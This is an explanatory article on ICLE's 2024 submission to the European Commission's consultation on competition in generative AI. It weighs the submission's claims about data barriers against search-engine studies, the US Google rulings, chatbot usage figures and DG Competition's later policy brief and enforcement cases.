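# Dirk Auer and ICLE's response to the EU consultation on competition in generative AI

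## The 2024 consultation and what ICLE submitted

In January 2024, just over a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Commission asked for outside views on competition among companies that build and sell generative AI systems, which produce new text, images or other media on request. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its department DG Competition enforces EU competition law. Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research and policy centre in Portland, Oregon, replied on 11 March. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Manne and Auer (2024) advised the Commission to hold back. They argued that start-ups were thriving, that data protected the large platforms less than regulators assumed, and that early intervention could weaken the competition regulators wanted to preserve.

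The dispute is largely about when authorities should intervene. One or two companies have come to dominate some digital markets, and an authority that waits for proof of harm may find little competition left to protect. But an authority that acts early can also hold back the wrong companies. In early 2024 OpenAI led the market for chatbots, and its most plausible challengers included Google and Meta, two of the companies regulators worried about most.

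### The two calls

The Commission opened two calls for contributions on 9 January 2024, one on generative AI and one on virtual worlds (immersive online environments where avatars represent people). Both closed on 11 March, and anyone could answer either or both. The calls were part of a wider inquiry. According to the announcement, republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*, the Commission also sent requests for information to several large digital companies and was examining agreements between such companies and AI developers. It was also checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules.

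In its call document, *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI*, the European Commission explained why it was asking so early. It wrote that digital markets can be fast-moving and innovative, but some have features that entrench a company and make harmful conduct "difficult to address afterwards". It had in mind network effects (a service becomes more valuable as more people use it), users' failure to "multi-home" (use several rival services side by side), and "tipping" (a market swings to a single supplier).

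The Commission then asked twelve questions about generative AI, offered "for orientation only", so respondents could choose which subjects to address. Several asked which inputs a company needs to build, train and distribute an AI system, what makes a supplier successful, and who will end up earning the money. The second question asked for the main barriers to entry and expansion. A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that makes it hard for new firms to compete with established ones. The Commission wanted respondents to link each barrier to a particular component, which is sensible because a shortage of computing power and a shortage of data would need different remedies.

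In its seventh question, the Commission asked what role data plays in supplying generative AI and which characteristics of data matter. The answer depends largely on whether AI markets have a strong data-network effect, a loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. Manne and Auer take an example from the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright. When people correct the suggestions of Grammarly, an AI writing assistant, the company can use those corrections to improve its suggestions to everyone else. If the loop is powerful, a company with a vast user base starts with a lead that a cleverer newcomer may never close, but that lead is worth much less if the loop weakens after a modest amount of data.

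The European Commission also asked whether firms active at several stages of the supply chain have an advantage, and why large companies invest in small AI developers or buy them. It asked whether open-source systems compete effectively with proprietary ones, and whether a lack of interoperability (the ability of different companies' components to work together) puts competition at risk. Its last two questions were whether generative AI would make it necessary to adapt the legal concepts of EU antitrust, and whether the Commission would have to change its investigation tools and practices.

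### The legal tools

Three of the Commission's tools long predate generative AI. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. A price-fixing cartel is a clear example. The article exempts agreements whose benefits justify the restriction and are fairly shared with consumers. In AI, the Commission might examine a contract that ties a model developer to a single cloud provider.

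Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position but not dominance itself. The Commission has to show that a company is dominant in a defined market and that it abused that position, for instance by making customers who want one product take another as well. A dominant software supplier that bundled its own chatbot with an office package could face that charge, though the Commission would have to prove harm to competition.

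Under merger control, companies above certain turnover thresholds must notify the Commission before one takes control of another, and the Commission can block the deal or attach conditions. For example, it allowed Google to buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, on condition that Google keep data from Fitbit devices out of its advertising business. Merger control is harder to apply to AI partnerships, because a large company can invest billions in a developer without clearly acquiring control. This is why the Commission carried out its preliminary check on Microsoft and OpenAI.

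The Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, instead sets conduct rules in advance for very large digital platforms. It lists "core platform services", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Generative AI is not listed as its own category. A company that provides a listed service on a sufficient scale can be designated a gatekeeper, which binds it to the DMA's obligations. The usual test requires a certain financial size and at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers may not, for example, combine personal data from different services without the user's consent, and a gatekeeper that runs a designated search engine must share certain search data with rival search engines on fair terms. The Commission named the first six gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon,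 Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) in September 2023, and they had to comply from 7 March 2024, four days before the consultation closed.

The Commission judges conduct case by case under Articles 101 and 102, using evidence about a particular company and market. The company can argue that its conduct was harmless or even good for consumers. This protects useful conduct from a blanket ban, but it is slow. The Commission opened its formal investigation of Google's Android contracts in April 2015 and imposed a fine in July 2018, and litigation continued for years. Under the DMA, the Commission has to show only that a gatekeeper broke a rule, not that the breach damaged competition, so enforcement should be faster. But legislators must guess in advance which conduct will do harm, and a rule written for mature search engines or app stores may suit a young technology badly. Merger control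 shares features of both approaches, because the Commission examines each deal separately but has to predict its effects.

### Manne, Auer and ICLE

Manne founded ICLE in 2009 and is its president. Before that, Manne taught at Lewis & Clark Law School and worked in Microsoft's legal and corporate affairs department, according to the NYU Review of Law & Social Change's *Geoffrey A. Manne*. Auer was ICLE's director of competition policy in 2024. The two had written together on data and market power, notably in a 2021 law review article, "Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia". They cite its survey of the research to support their case in 2024.

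ICLE promotes "law and economics", the use of economic analysis to judge legal rules, and calls itself nonpartisan. The legal news service Law360 called it a "right-leaning think tank" that opposed efforts by US enforcers to reshape antitrust. ICLE reproduced the passage in *Geoff Manne on the Google Search Antitrust Case*.

ICLE discloses the types of supporters it has but not their names. According to its *About Us*, it is privately funded, takes no government grants and does no contract research, and its backers include "industry partners" as well as affiliated institutions and individuals. It files its US tax returns under its legal name, International Policy Network. ProPublica's *International Policy Network* lists revenue of $5.9 million in 2023 and $7.4 million in 2024, nearly all of it from contributions, but does not identify the contributors.

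InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, used donors' own filings to trace some of ICLE's funding. The Charles Koch Institute gave $592,000 in 2021, about 12% of ICLE's revenue that year. The Sarah Scaife Foundation gave $125,000 in 2022. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, gave $100,000 the same year, about 2% of ICLE's 2022 revenue.

Google's support is harder to measure. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the large technology companies, described ICLE as Google-funded in *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers* (2018). It acknowledged that Manne had disclosed the support in testimony to Congress and in some opinion pieces, but counted a disclosure in only four of ten policy papers from 2010 to 2016. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, a 2025 list of the groups that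 receive the largest contributions from its US policy team, included "International Policy Network (IPN)". That matches ICLE's legal name and very probably means ICLE, though Google gave no amount. The list also includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress, so being on it is little evidence of a group's views.

None of this shows who paid for ICLE's work on AI in 2024, and Manne and Auer gave no funding statement in their comments. Google would gain if the Commission accepted that large platforms should be free to compete in AI without special restraint. This overlap of interests is a reason to check the evidence independently, but not to presume the argument false.

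### The AI submission

The comments on generative AI (hereafter "the AI submission") contained little new material. In February 2024, Manne and Auer (2024) had made the same argument in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, an article in the competition-law periodical *CPI Antitrust Chronicle*, under nearly the same headings and for long stretches in the same words. The article quotes the Commission's question on data, so they already had the consultation in view when they wrote it. For the Commission, they added an executive summary and toned down some phrases. They had written in the article that the technology giants had been "unable" to use their data to outcompete start-ups, and changed this to "largely unable" in the submission. In the summary, they also addressed the Commission's inquiries more directly, warning that authorities may remove a source of competition for the current leaders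 if they threaten to step in whenever a large company builds generative AI into its products or forms a partnership with a start-up.

The AI submission has four parts. In the first, Manne and Auer describe the calls for intervention and trace them to regret among enforcers, who believe they acted too late against the previous generation of internet platforms. In the second, they explain the theory of data-network effects and its use in merger and antitrust cases, and argue that its empirical support is thin. In the third, on generative AI, they cite the early success of OpenAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, and argue that engineering and data quality matter more than data quantity. In the fourth, they draw five lessons, chiefly that having enough data matters more than having the most, and that how a company uses data matters more than how much it owns. They conclude from these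 lessons that intervention to correct supposed data barriers is likely to do more harm than good.

Manne and Auer answer the seventh question and, through it, the second, but they skip much of the Commission's list, including open-source models and interoperability. They quote the US Federal Trade Commission's warning that large incumbents control computing power as well as data, but do not examine whether access to chips or cloud computing keeps newcomers out. The Commission let respondents choose which questions to answer, but the narrow focus limits what the argument can prove, because even a complete refutation of the data barrier would not rule out other barriers.

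ICLE is also less categorical than its summary suggests. It says AI markets "remain in flux" and concedes that the platforms' existing services could become an advantage once the industry has to make money and operate at scale. It also accepts that "sensible enforcement" is vital. Its objection is to the presumption that a company with a great deal of data must have market power.

The AI submission never names the DMA, although ICLE later campaigned about it. The Commission's call doesn't name it either, and the call's last two questions concern antitrust concepts and investigation tools. Manne and Auer (2024) did mention the DMA in a second *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, submitted the same day in response to the call on virtual worlds. They listed it among the rules that already covered most business in virtual worlds, and urged the Commission to look for gaps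 in those rules before adding to them.

In the AI submission, Manne and Auer come closest to addressing whether the DMA should cover AI in a short passage on remedies. They write that mandated data sharing, which they describe as a solution "championed by EU policymakers", may sometimes dampen competition. This bears on the DMA, which requires designated search engines to share data, but it is a general doubt about one remedy and does not address whether the DMA should cover AI. They make a similar complaint about the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, because it makes data about consumers harder to acquire. Their closing sentence warns against "competition or regulatory intervention" to correct data barriers. ICLE argued the question of the DMA's coverage of AI mostly in other submissions.

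## Does more data protect large firms?

A data-network effect would protect a company in the market where it collects its data. Competition authorities also worry that a company will take data from the market it leads and use it in a neighbouring one, for instance by using search data to compete in chatbots.

### How the loop works

Manne and Auer take their theory mainly from Hagiu and Wright, who distinguish two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, a company uses data from many customers to improve the product for all of them. In within-user learning, it uses data about one customer to improve the product for that customer alone. Their examples, in Oxera's *Is knowledge power?*, include self-driving systems, which become more accurate with more driving and testing, and smart thermostats, which adapt to the person using them. According to Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive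 advantage*, across-user learning brings in more customers, while within-user learning makes an existing customer use the product more.

The difference matters for new competitors. Across-user learning gives a large company an edge even with people who have never tried its product. Within-user learning gives it no edge with those people and mostly helps it keep its existing customers, because anyone who leaves must start again with a product that doesn't know their habits.

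*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) presents a mathematical model of companies that compete while learning in these ways. In the model, a company's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve, how that curve differs from its rival's, how much data each has accumulated, and what customers believe. A leader with ten times the data gains little if both companies have reached the flat part of the curve, but a lot if the newcomer is still at the bottom of a steep one.

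Hagiu and Wright are themselves wary of claims about lock-in. In Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021), they wrote that better AI and public datasets had largely removed the value of unique customer data in some applications, such as speech recognition. Ordinary network effects tend to last longer, because an extra person on a messaging service is someone new to talk to even when millions have already joined. The strength of the data loop in any particular market has to be measured, because a theoretical model cannot establish it.

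Manne and Auer also object to the theory on principle. Companies use data to improve or subsidise their products. If data is a barrier to entry, they argue, then any improvement or price cut by an established company is too, and regulators end up treating competition as the problem. Companies would have to hold back improvements so that more rivals could survive.

This objection is a good argument against punishing a company for being better, but a weaker one against calling data a barrier. EU law already separates dominance from abuse, so an authority can recognise that a lead is hard to overcome without treating it as unlawful. The objection also doesn't apply when a company gets its data other than through a better product, as a US court found Google did.

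### What the studies measured

Manne and Auer say there is "scant empirical evidence" for data-network effects, and they cite two reviews to show that returns to data diminish. Tucker (2019), in *Digital Data, Platforms and the Usual [Antitrust] Suspects*, examined whether the data of companies such as Google, Facebook, Uber and Amazon adds to concerns about network effects and switching costs, and whether data is an "essential facility", an input that rivals cannot do without. Manne and Auer quote Tucker's finding of "little evidence of economies of scale and scope in digital data" where one would expect to find them. The second review is their own 2021 survey of returns to scale in data, a broader subject than data-network effects. They concluded that data does not produce increasing returns and that claims of "extreme" returns to scale in the technology sector are greatly overblown.

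Diminishing returns to data support Auer and ICLE's case on popular questions but much less on rare ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a service's error rate on a question is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times people have asked it. The error rate is 100% after one example, 10% after 100 and 5% after 400. Suppose also that a large service has 100 times as much data as a small one. On a popular question, the large service has a million examples and an error rate of 0.1%, while the small one has 10,000 examples and an error rate of 1%. Few users would notice the difference. On a rare question, the large service has 100 examples and an error rate of 10%, while the small one has a single example and an error rate of 100%.

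Diminishing returns therefore protect newcomers on common tasks but not on rare ones. The 2021 survey also rejects the claim that data has increasing returns, with each new batch worth more than the last, but regulators don't need a claim that strong. A large company can stay ahead as long as extra data still helps a little and users can pick the best product at no extra cost.

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in a real search engine. They worked with Cliqz, a small German company, in April 2020. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same queries using different amounts of its data on past searches, from 0.1% to 100%. Human assessors then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine they came from. For popular queries, quality stopped improving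 at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse on rare queries than on popular ones.

The rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, so a search engine cannot ignore them. But the experiment could not show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with more data. Klein and colleagues say data sharing is necessary for more competition in search, but probably not sufficient. One of them, Jens Prüfer, had been arguing for data sharing since 2012.

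Other studies have found similar effects. Klein and colleagues describe a field experiment at a smaller Chinese search engine that had been using the market leader's data for its search suggestions. When the researchers removed that access, users clicked on the suggestions 4.6% less often. Schaefer and Sapi found that more data improved Yahoo's search results and that personal information made the search engine learn faster. The two kinds of learning can therefore reinforce each other in practice.

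*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), gives ICLE more support. Using internal records from Microsoft's Bing, they estimated that returns to data are positive but diminishing, with each doubling of the data adding the same small improvement. They predict that if Bing had Google's data, the share of searches on which users click a result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work speculative because it needs strong assumptions.

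Allcott and colleagues put much more weight on habit and unfamiliarity. In their experiment with 2,354 US desktop users, only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing when simply asked to choose a search engine. Among those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, a third kept using it afterwards without further payment. The researchers estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if users were fully attentive, well informed and free of switching costs. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.

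The two studies can be reconciled. Cliqz was tiny and had very little data on rare queries, while Bing already had a great deal, so Google's data would improve Bing's results less. On this evidence, a lack of data is a serious obstacle for a small entrant in search but a minor one for a company the size of Microsoft. As Manne and Auer say, a firm may need less data to have "enough" than to have "the most", but a start-up can still have far too little.

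This evidence comes from a small literature. Manne and Auer point out that the Furman Report, an influential 2019 review of digital competition for the UK government, cited only two empirical studies on the data advantage, which contradicted each other. That is a fair criticism of confident policymakers. But Farronato (2025), in *Digital Platforms as Information Aggregators*, attributes the shortage of empirical work on platforms partly to the companies, which resist collaborating on questions that carry regulatory risk. The lack of published studies is therefore only weak evidence that the effect is small.

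### The Google search case

In March 2024, Manne and Auer wrote that enforcers' fears about data rested on "little to no empirical evidence" in economics or in the records of individual cases. Five months later, a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine. The court found that these contracts kept rivals from collecting the queries and related data they needed to compete.

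Google trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of user data. Bing would need more than 17 years, roughly sixteen times as long, to receive as much, according to the 2025 ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*.

The court's findings weaken ICLE's general claim about evidence and show why its objection in principle is too broad. Google's data advantage came partly from contracts that kept users away from other search engines, so limiting those contracts does not penalise Google for having a better product. But the case was about search, and it doesn't follow that search data gives Google the same advantage in chatbots.

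Manne and Auer give several reasons to think that more data doesn't protect large firms. The most useful data is often specific to the task, so a travel start-up would learn more from a booking site's records than from Google's broad profiles of its users. They also argue that a small, carefully selected set of images can improve an image generator more than a huge unsorted one, and that synthetic (computer-generated) data may replace some real data. Finally, they say that companies such as OpenAI rely largely on public datasets, and give GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is a poor example because it contains only about 8,500 school maths problems, which can help to improve or test a model's reasoning but are far too few to train a general chatbot.

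Search can still help a chatbot through "grounding", in which the model consults search results before it replies. Developers often use this to make answers more current and accurate. In its 2025 remedies ruling in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that OpenAI had sought a partnership with Google for this purpose and that Google had declined. Microsoft could ground some of its Copilot answers in its own search engine, Bing. An established search company therefore controls search results that chatbot developers want.

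Google's data was not enough to give it the lead in generative AI. ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2024, and the court also found that Google's models had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy or on other technical benchmarks. This is better evidence than anything in the AI submission for ICLE's narrower claim that owning a great deal of data does not guarantee success in generative AI.

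### The market record

Manne and Auer's own evidence on generative AI was mostly about usage. They put ChatGPT's market share at an estimated 60%, but warned that reliable numbers were "somewhat elusive". In April 2023, ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors and Google's Bard had 19.5 million, though Google had opened Bard to the public only the month before. Similarweb, the web-traffic company whose article they cite for the comparison, reported in the article's headline that Bard had grown 187% in May while ChatGPT's growth flattened.

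The gap nevertheless remained wide, as two later estimates from the Google case show. By then Google had renamed Bard as Gemini.

| Date and measure | Source of estimate | ChatGPT | Google's Bard or Gemini | Meta AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, unique visitors | Similarweb | 206.7 million | 19.5 million | – | – |
| December 2024, US market share | OpenAI | about 85% | 7% | – | 3% |
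| March 2025, daily queries | Google | 1.2 billion | 140 million | over 200 million | – |

These rows measure different things, so they do not form a trend. OpenAI's calculation also included no share for Meta AI, which ranked second in Google's estimate three months later. ChatGPT received about 70% of the queries across the six chatbots that Google counted.

More than two years after ChatGPT's launch, neither Google nor Meta had turned its data into a lead among chatbots. This supports ICLE's argument and counts against the Furman Report's suggestion that existing large companies might be best placed to exploit AI because data is so important.

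But chatbot figures leave out part of Google's reach. Google also puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of its search results, and its chief executive agreed in court that 1.5 billion people were using them. These people didn't have to choose a new product or visit a new website. Google's advantage here is distribution, which it has whether or not its data improves the answers.

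The evidence on how easy it is to enter the market is also mixed. The court called generative AI "highly competitive", relying largely on testimony from witnesses for Google and OpenAI. New companies such as xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had quickly produced models that ranked among the ten best, but they had not attracted a comparable number of users. DeepSeek's chatbot had 50 million daily queries in March 2025, about 4% of ChatGPT's total.

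In their executive summary, Manne and Auer cite the growth of three start-ups, OpenAI, Midjourney and Anthropic, as evidence that the established companies could not easily extend their dominance. But Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. OpenAI's success is therefore poor evidence that a newcomer can succeed without a large platform's support.

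By the time of the remedies hearing, OpenAI had announced another $40 billion of funding, at a valuation of $300 billion. The court took such deals as a sign that capital was plentiful. They also indicate how expensive it is to compete at the frontier, since developers spend much of their money on computing power. Investors may cover that cost for a few promising companies, but it remains a barrier for the rest.

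Some companies avoid much of the cost. Perplexity, which makes an AI search service, adapts models that Meta, DeepSeek and others have already trained, and its valuation rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2024. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, sent to the US Justice Department that July, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) added to ICLE's case the argument that start-ups can build on open models without paying for the initial training. This is a good point, although such start-ups depend on larger developers to keep releasing their models. ICLE turned to the supply of chips in November, when Manne and colleagues answered a similar consultation in Japan.

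### The five takeaways and the risk of backfiring

Manne and Auer draw five lessons from their evidence in the AI submission:

1. Data can be very valuable, but its benefits tend to diminish beyond a certain threshold, so having enough matters more than having the most.
2. A platform's ability to generate valuable information does not depend on its number of users or on how much data it has already acquired.
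3. The most important datasets are not always proprietary.
4. Technological advances and engineering decisions matter far more to that ability than the amount of data a platform owns.
5. How a platform uses data is arguably more important than what data, or how much, it owns.

The lesson that more data brings diminishing benefits is well supported, except for rare queries. The claim that valuable information does not depend on past data is wrong for search, where quality changed when Klein and colleagues varied only the amount of data. The claim also goes further than Manne and Auer's own discussion, where they say only that more users do not necessarily lead to better information.

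Auer and ICLE rely on examples to argue that engineering matters. Google overtook Yahoo with fewer users and less data, Google and Apple beat Microsoft in smartphones, and TikTok grew despite Instagram's much larger user base. These cases show that a data lead can be overcome, but they include only newcomers that won. Google's win over Yahoo also doesn't show that search stayed open to later entrants, because Google then became the monopolist that a US court found had "no true competitor".

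OpenAI's early success is also weak evidence about how hard it is to enter now, because no established company had a popular chatbot when it entered. Manne and Auer also suggest that the large platforms' existing services held them back, a version of the "innovator's dilemma", in which successful companies are slow to adopt a technology that doesn't fit their business. If so, OpenAI may have won because Google and Meta were slow to use their advantages, and the value of their data was never properly tested.

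Manne and Auer say they cannot settle how the start-ups succeeded or whether the older companies will overtake them. They also hedge their warning about intervention, writing that there is "at least a case to be made" that the strongest competition for the AI leaders will come from the large platforms, although "nothing is certain at this stage". They argue that if regulators discourage Google and Meta from competing, OpenAI will face less pressure and consumers will lose.

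The later figures support the prediction about where competition would come from. In March 2025, ChatGPT's two largest rivals in Google's estimate were Meta AI and Gemini, so a rule that kept Meta or Google out of the market would have removed a major challenger. But the argument is weak when applied to Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main backer. Examining Microsoft's investment would put pressure on OpenAI and its backer, so it is hard to see how that would shield OpenAI.

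Intervention can also be narrower than the warning implies. In 2025 the US court barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app, but let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying partners to carry its products. Google could still challenge ChatGPT, and rivals could compete for a place on the same phones.

ICLE's position has a deeper tension. If data gives leaders little protection and new companies can enter easily, other start-ups should be able to threaten OpenAI's lead, and consumers would not depend so heavily on Google and Meta to challenge it. Manne and Auer doubt that start-ups will be enough. They may be right, but then something other than data must be holding small companies back, most obviously money, computing power or access to users.

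## What the Commission's policy brief concluded

In September 2024, six months after the consultation closed, three DG Competition officials published a policy brief on what they had learned, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024). They reported that people in the industry saw it as very dynamic and that the strength of data loops was still uncertain. Manne and Auer could have accepted both points, but the officials also listed possible barriers to entry that the AI submission barely mentions and said DG Competition would stay alert to anticompetitive conduct.

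### The evidence

DG Competition received about 120 contributions on generative AI, most of them from companies or business representatives. The rest came from academics, policy groups, civil society, law firms and public authorities. Kowalski and colleagues also drew on interviews, a workshop held on 28 June 2024 and market investigations then under way.

Such evidence helps show where companies run into trouble. A developer knows whether it can get enough chips, and companies can describe contracts that outsiders never see. The evidence is much weaker for judging how common or serious a problem is. The respondents chose to write in, and many had money at stake. A start-up gains if the Commission secures it cheaper cloud computing, while a cloud company gains if the Commission does nothing. Kowalski and colleagues cite the responses in bulk, by question number, without reporting how many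 respondents held each view. The market investigations are a more reliable source because the Commission can fine companies that give misleading answers to its formal requests, but the public cannot check those answers.

According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024), staff wrote the policy brief, and it does not represent an official Commission position.

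### Who urged caution and who urged action

ICLE was one of the policy groups that replied. The Global Antitrust Institute at George Mason University and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also urged caution. At the workshop, Olivier Guersent, the head of DG Competition, said that a number of contributors wanted regulation to come neither too early nor too late.

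One workshop panel came closer to ICLE's position. According to Vandenborre's summary for the law firm Skadden, *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, the panellists agreed that start-ups need partnerships with large companies to get scarce inputs, and warned that over-enforcement could deter large companies from entering more such partnerships. Two of the four panellists came from companies with an interest in these deals. One was a competition lawyer from Google, and the other was the general counsel of Mistral AI, a French developer that has a partnership with Microsoft.

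Eight civil society groups took the opposite view in a joint submission. They included the Open Markets Institute, the Mozilla Foundation (whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser, a rival to Google's Chrome) and the AI Now Institute. They wrote that power in the sector was "already highly concentrated", because a few companies control the cloud computing, chips and app stores that developers depend on. Start-ups therefore accept money and computing power from these companies, and in return give them privileged access to their technology. Neither side then has much reason to compete hard, because the start-up could lose its support and the large company would damage its own investment.

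AI Now and its allies concluded that the Commission could not wait for proof of harm. They asked for a power to investigate and remedy problems across a whole market, without a case against a particular company. They also wanted acquisitions by dominant companies to be presumed illegal unless the buyer can show otherwise.

Both sides cited OpenAI. Manne and Auer treated it as a start-up that had outcompeted the platforms, while AI Now and its allies treated it as one that had come to depend on a platform. Both descriptions are accurate. The civil society groups explain that dependence well, but it is a weaker basis for presuming acquisitions illegal, especially since they concede that some of the harms they describe "remain hypothetical".

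Kowalski and colleagues did not adopt either side's programme. They worked within existing competition law and did not presume that large companies' deals were harmful. They did not attribute views to individual respondents, so the policy brief does not show whether ICLE's comments influenced it.

### Data, chips and staff

Kowalski and colleagues describe data loops in more detail than Manne and Auer do. A developer cannot keep adding new data to a finished model, because pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of training) takes too much time and money to repeat constantly. But it can still learn from users after release, for instance from their corrections or the documents they upload, which could be enough to start a loop.

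The officials measured none of this, so Manne and Auer's complaint about thin evidence applies here too. But the officials claim only that the effect is possible and could become a barrier, which is reasonable given what researchers have found about search engines.

Kowalski and colleagues differ more sharply from Manne and Auer over data that developers have to buy. They agree that public data has worked well so far, but doubt that it will be enough in future, because copyright law is uncertain and developers need new, specialised datasets. Large companies were already paying publishers and news outlets for high-quality content, at prices that few start-ups could match without a large platform's backing.

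ICLE's case does not refute this concern and may strengthen it. If the quality of data matters more than the quantity, as Manne and Auer argue, a company that cannot afford good data is at a greater disadvantage. The two sides are closer on synthetic data, which Kowalski and colleagues call useful but not a complete substitute for real data.

The policy brief goes well beyond ICLE's case on computing power. At the end of 2023, buyers waited nearly 12 months for an H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI developers wanted. By the time Kowalski and colleagues wrote, the wait had fallen to three or four months, but each chip reportedly cost up to $30,000 or $40,000. At the lower price, a developer that needed 5,000 chips would pay $150 million, excluding electricity and staff. The shorter wait supports ICLE's general point that bottlenecks in a young market can ease without intervention, but the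 price was still far more than most start-ups could afford.

Renting computing power from a cloud company avoids the initial purchase, but Kowalski and colleagues report that customers find it hard to switch supplier, partly because of discounts for committed spending and poor compatibility between services.

The policy brief also points out that generative AI is expensive to run, since every answer uses computing power, and argues that this strongly favours large companies. That is less clear than it sounds, because a cost that rises with every user gives a large company less of an advantage than a one-off cost it can spread over millions of people. But high running costs do hurt a newcomer that has to lose money while it grows, particularly if it rents its computers from a competitor.

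Skilled staff were also scarce. Start-ups could offer shares, but some respondents said these firms struggled to match salaries at large US companies. However, the consultation produced little evidence that contracts were preventing AI engineers from changing jobs. Kowalski and colleagues also say that open-source models and smaller models that run on a phone make entry easier.

### Five risks and three benefits

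Kowalski and colleagues list five theories of harm, meaning accounts of how a practice or merger would damage competition:

1. **Control of inputs.** A large company could keep scarce resources from its rivals. For example, a dominant cloud company that also develops AI could refuse to rent computers to competing developers.
2. **Control of distribution.** A company could use its market power to favour its own AI products. It might run a marketplace for AI models and display its own above everyone else's.
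3. **Agreements between competitors.** Two developers working on a joint project could, for instance, tell each other their planned prices and stop undercutting one another.
4. **Margin squeeze.** A company that supplies its own competitors could leave them no room for profit. Suppose it charges a rival €10 per user for computing power and sells its own chatbot for €9. The rival cannot match that price without losing money.
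5. **Killer acquisitions.** A company could buy a promising start-up to shut down a future competitor. In a "reverse" killer acquisition, the buyer abandons its own competing project instead.

The officials describe these as possible concerns, not as practices they had found. Most are familiar from older cases, such as those in which the Commission penalised Google for favouring its own shopping service and for tying its apps to Android.

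The policy brief also lists three ways in which a partnership could benefit consumers. Two companies with different skills may create a product that neither could make alone. They may also spread expertise that leads others to innovate, and they may cut costs or reduce dependence on a scarce input. According to the brief, partnerships without exclusive rights can be good for competition, though some could still concentrate key inputs in a few hands. Manne and Auer had feared that every deal between a platform and a start-up would be treated as suspect, but the brief falls far short of that.

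### Microsoft, Inflection and Samsung

The policy brief also includes updates on three cases. DG Competition had preliminarily concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI on a lasting basis. It kept this view after OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive in November 2023 and gave Microsoft an observer's seat on its board. Without lasting control there was no merger to review, but DG Competition kept the partnership under scrutiny.

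Inflection was a small company that made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's employees, including its chief executive, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The Commission regarded this as a merger in substance, because Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses).

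But the deal fell below the turnover thresholds for EU review, so the Commission was relying on member states' requests to examine it. On 3 September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national authorities cannot refer a merger that they have no power to review themselves. The member states withdrew their requests, and the Commission did not review the deal. It is hard to call this premature enforcement, since the Commission believed the deal was a merger but could not examine its effects.

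The third case concerned Gemini Nano, a Google model small enough to run on a phone. In September 2024, DG Competition was examining whether Google's agreements with manufacturers such as Samsung made it harder for rival models to get onto the same devices. It had not accused Google of wrongdoing. The Commission later ordered Google to open Android to rival AI services, but it did so under the DMA, as Euronews reported in *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026).

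None of the three cases had led to a penalty or a ban when the policy brief appeared. But Manne and Auer had also warned about the threat of intervention. A company that expects months of questions may abandon a useful deal before anyone hears of it. That harm could be real, but these cases provide no evidence of its size.

### Meta and WhatsApp

The Commission acted much more forcefully against Meta. Until late 2025, other companies could offer their AI assistants to people on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through a connection for businesses. In October 2025, Meta announced a ban on rival general-purpose assistants. The ban took full effect in January 2026 and left only Meta AI. The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December and sent Meta formal objections in February. In March, Meta let the rivals return for a fee. Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to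 Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta offered a month of free access in May.

On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. It used interim measures, which are temporary orders it can issue before proving a case. To impose them, the Commission must show that a company appears "at first sight" to have broken the law and that competition faces an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). It had used this power only once before under the current procedural rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

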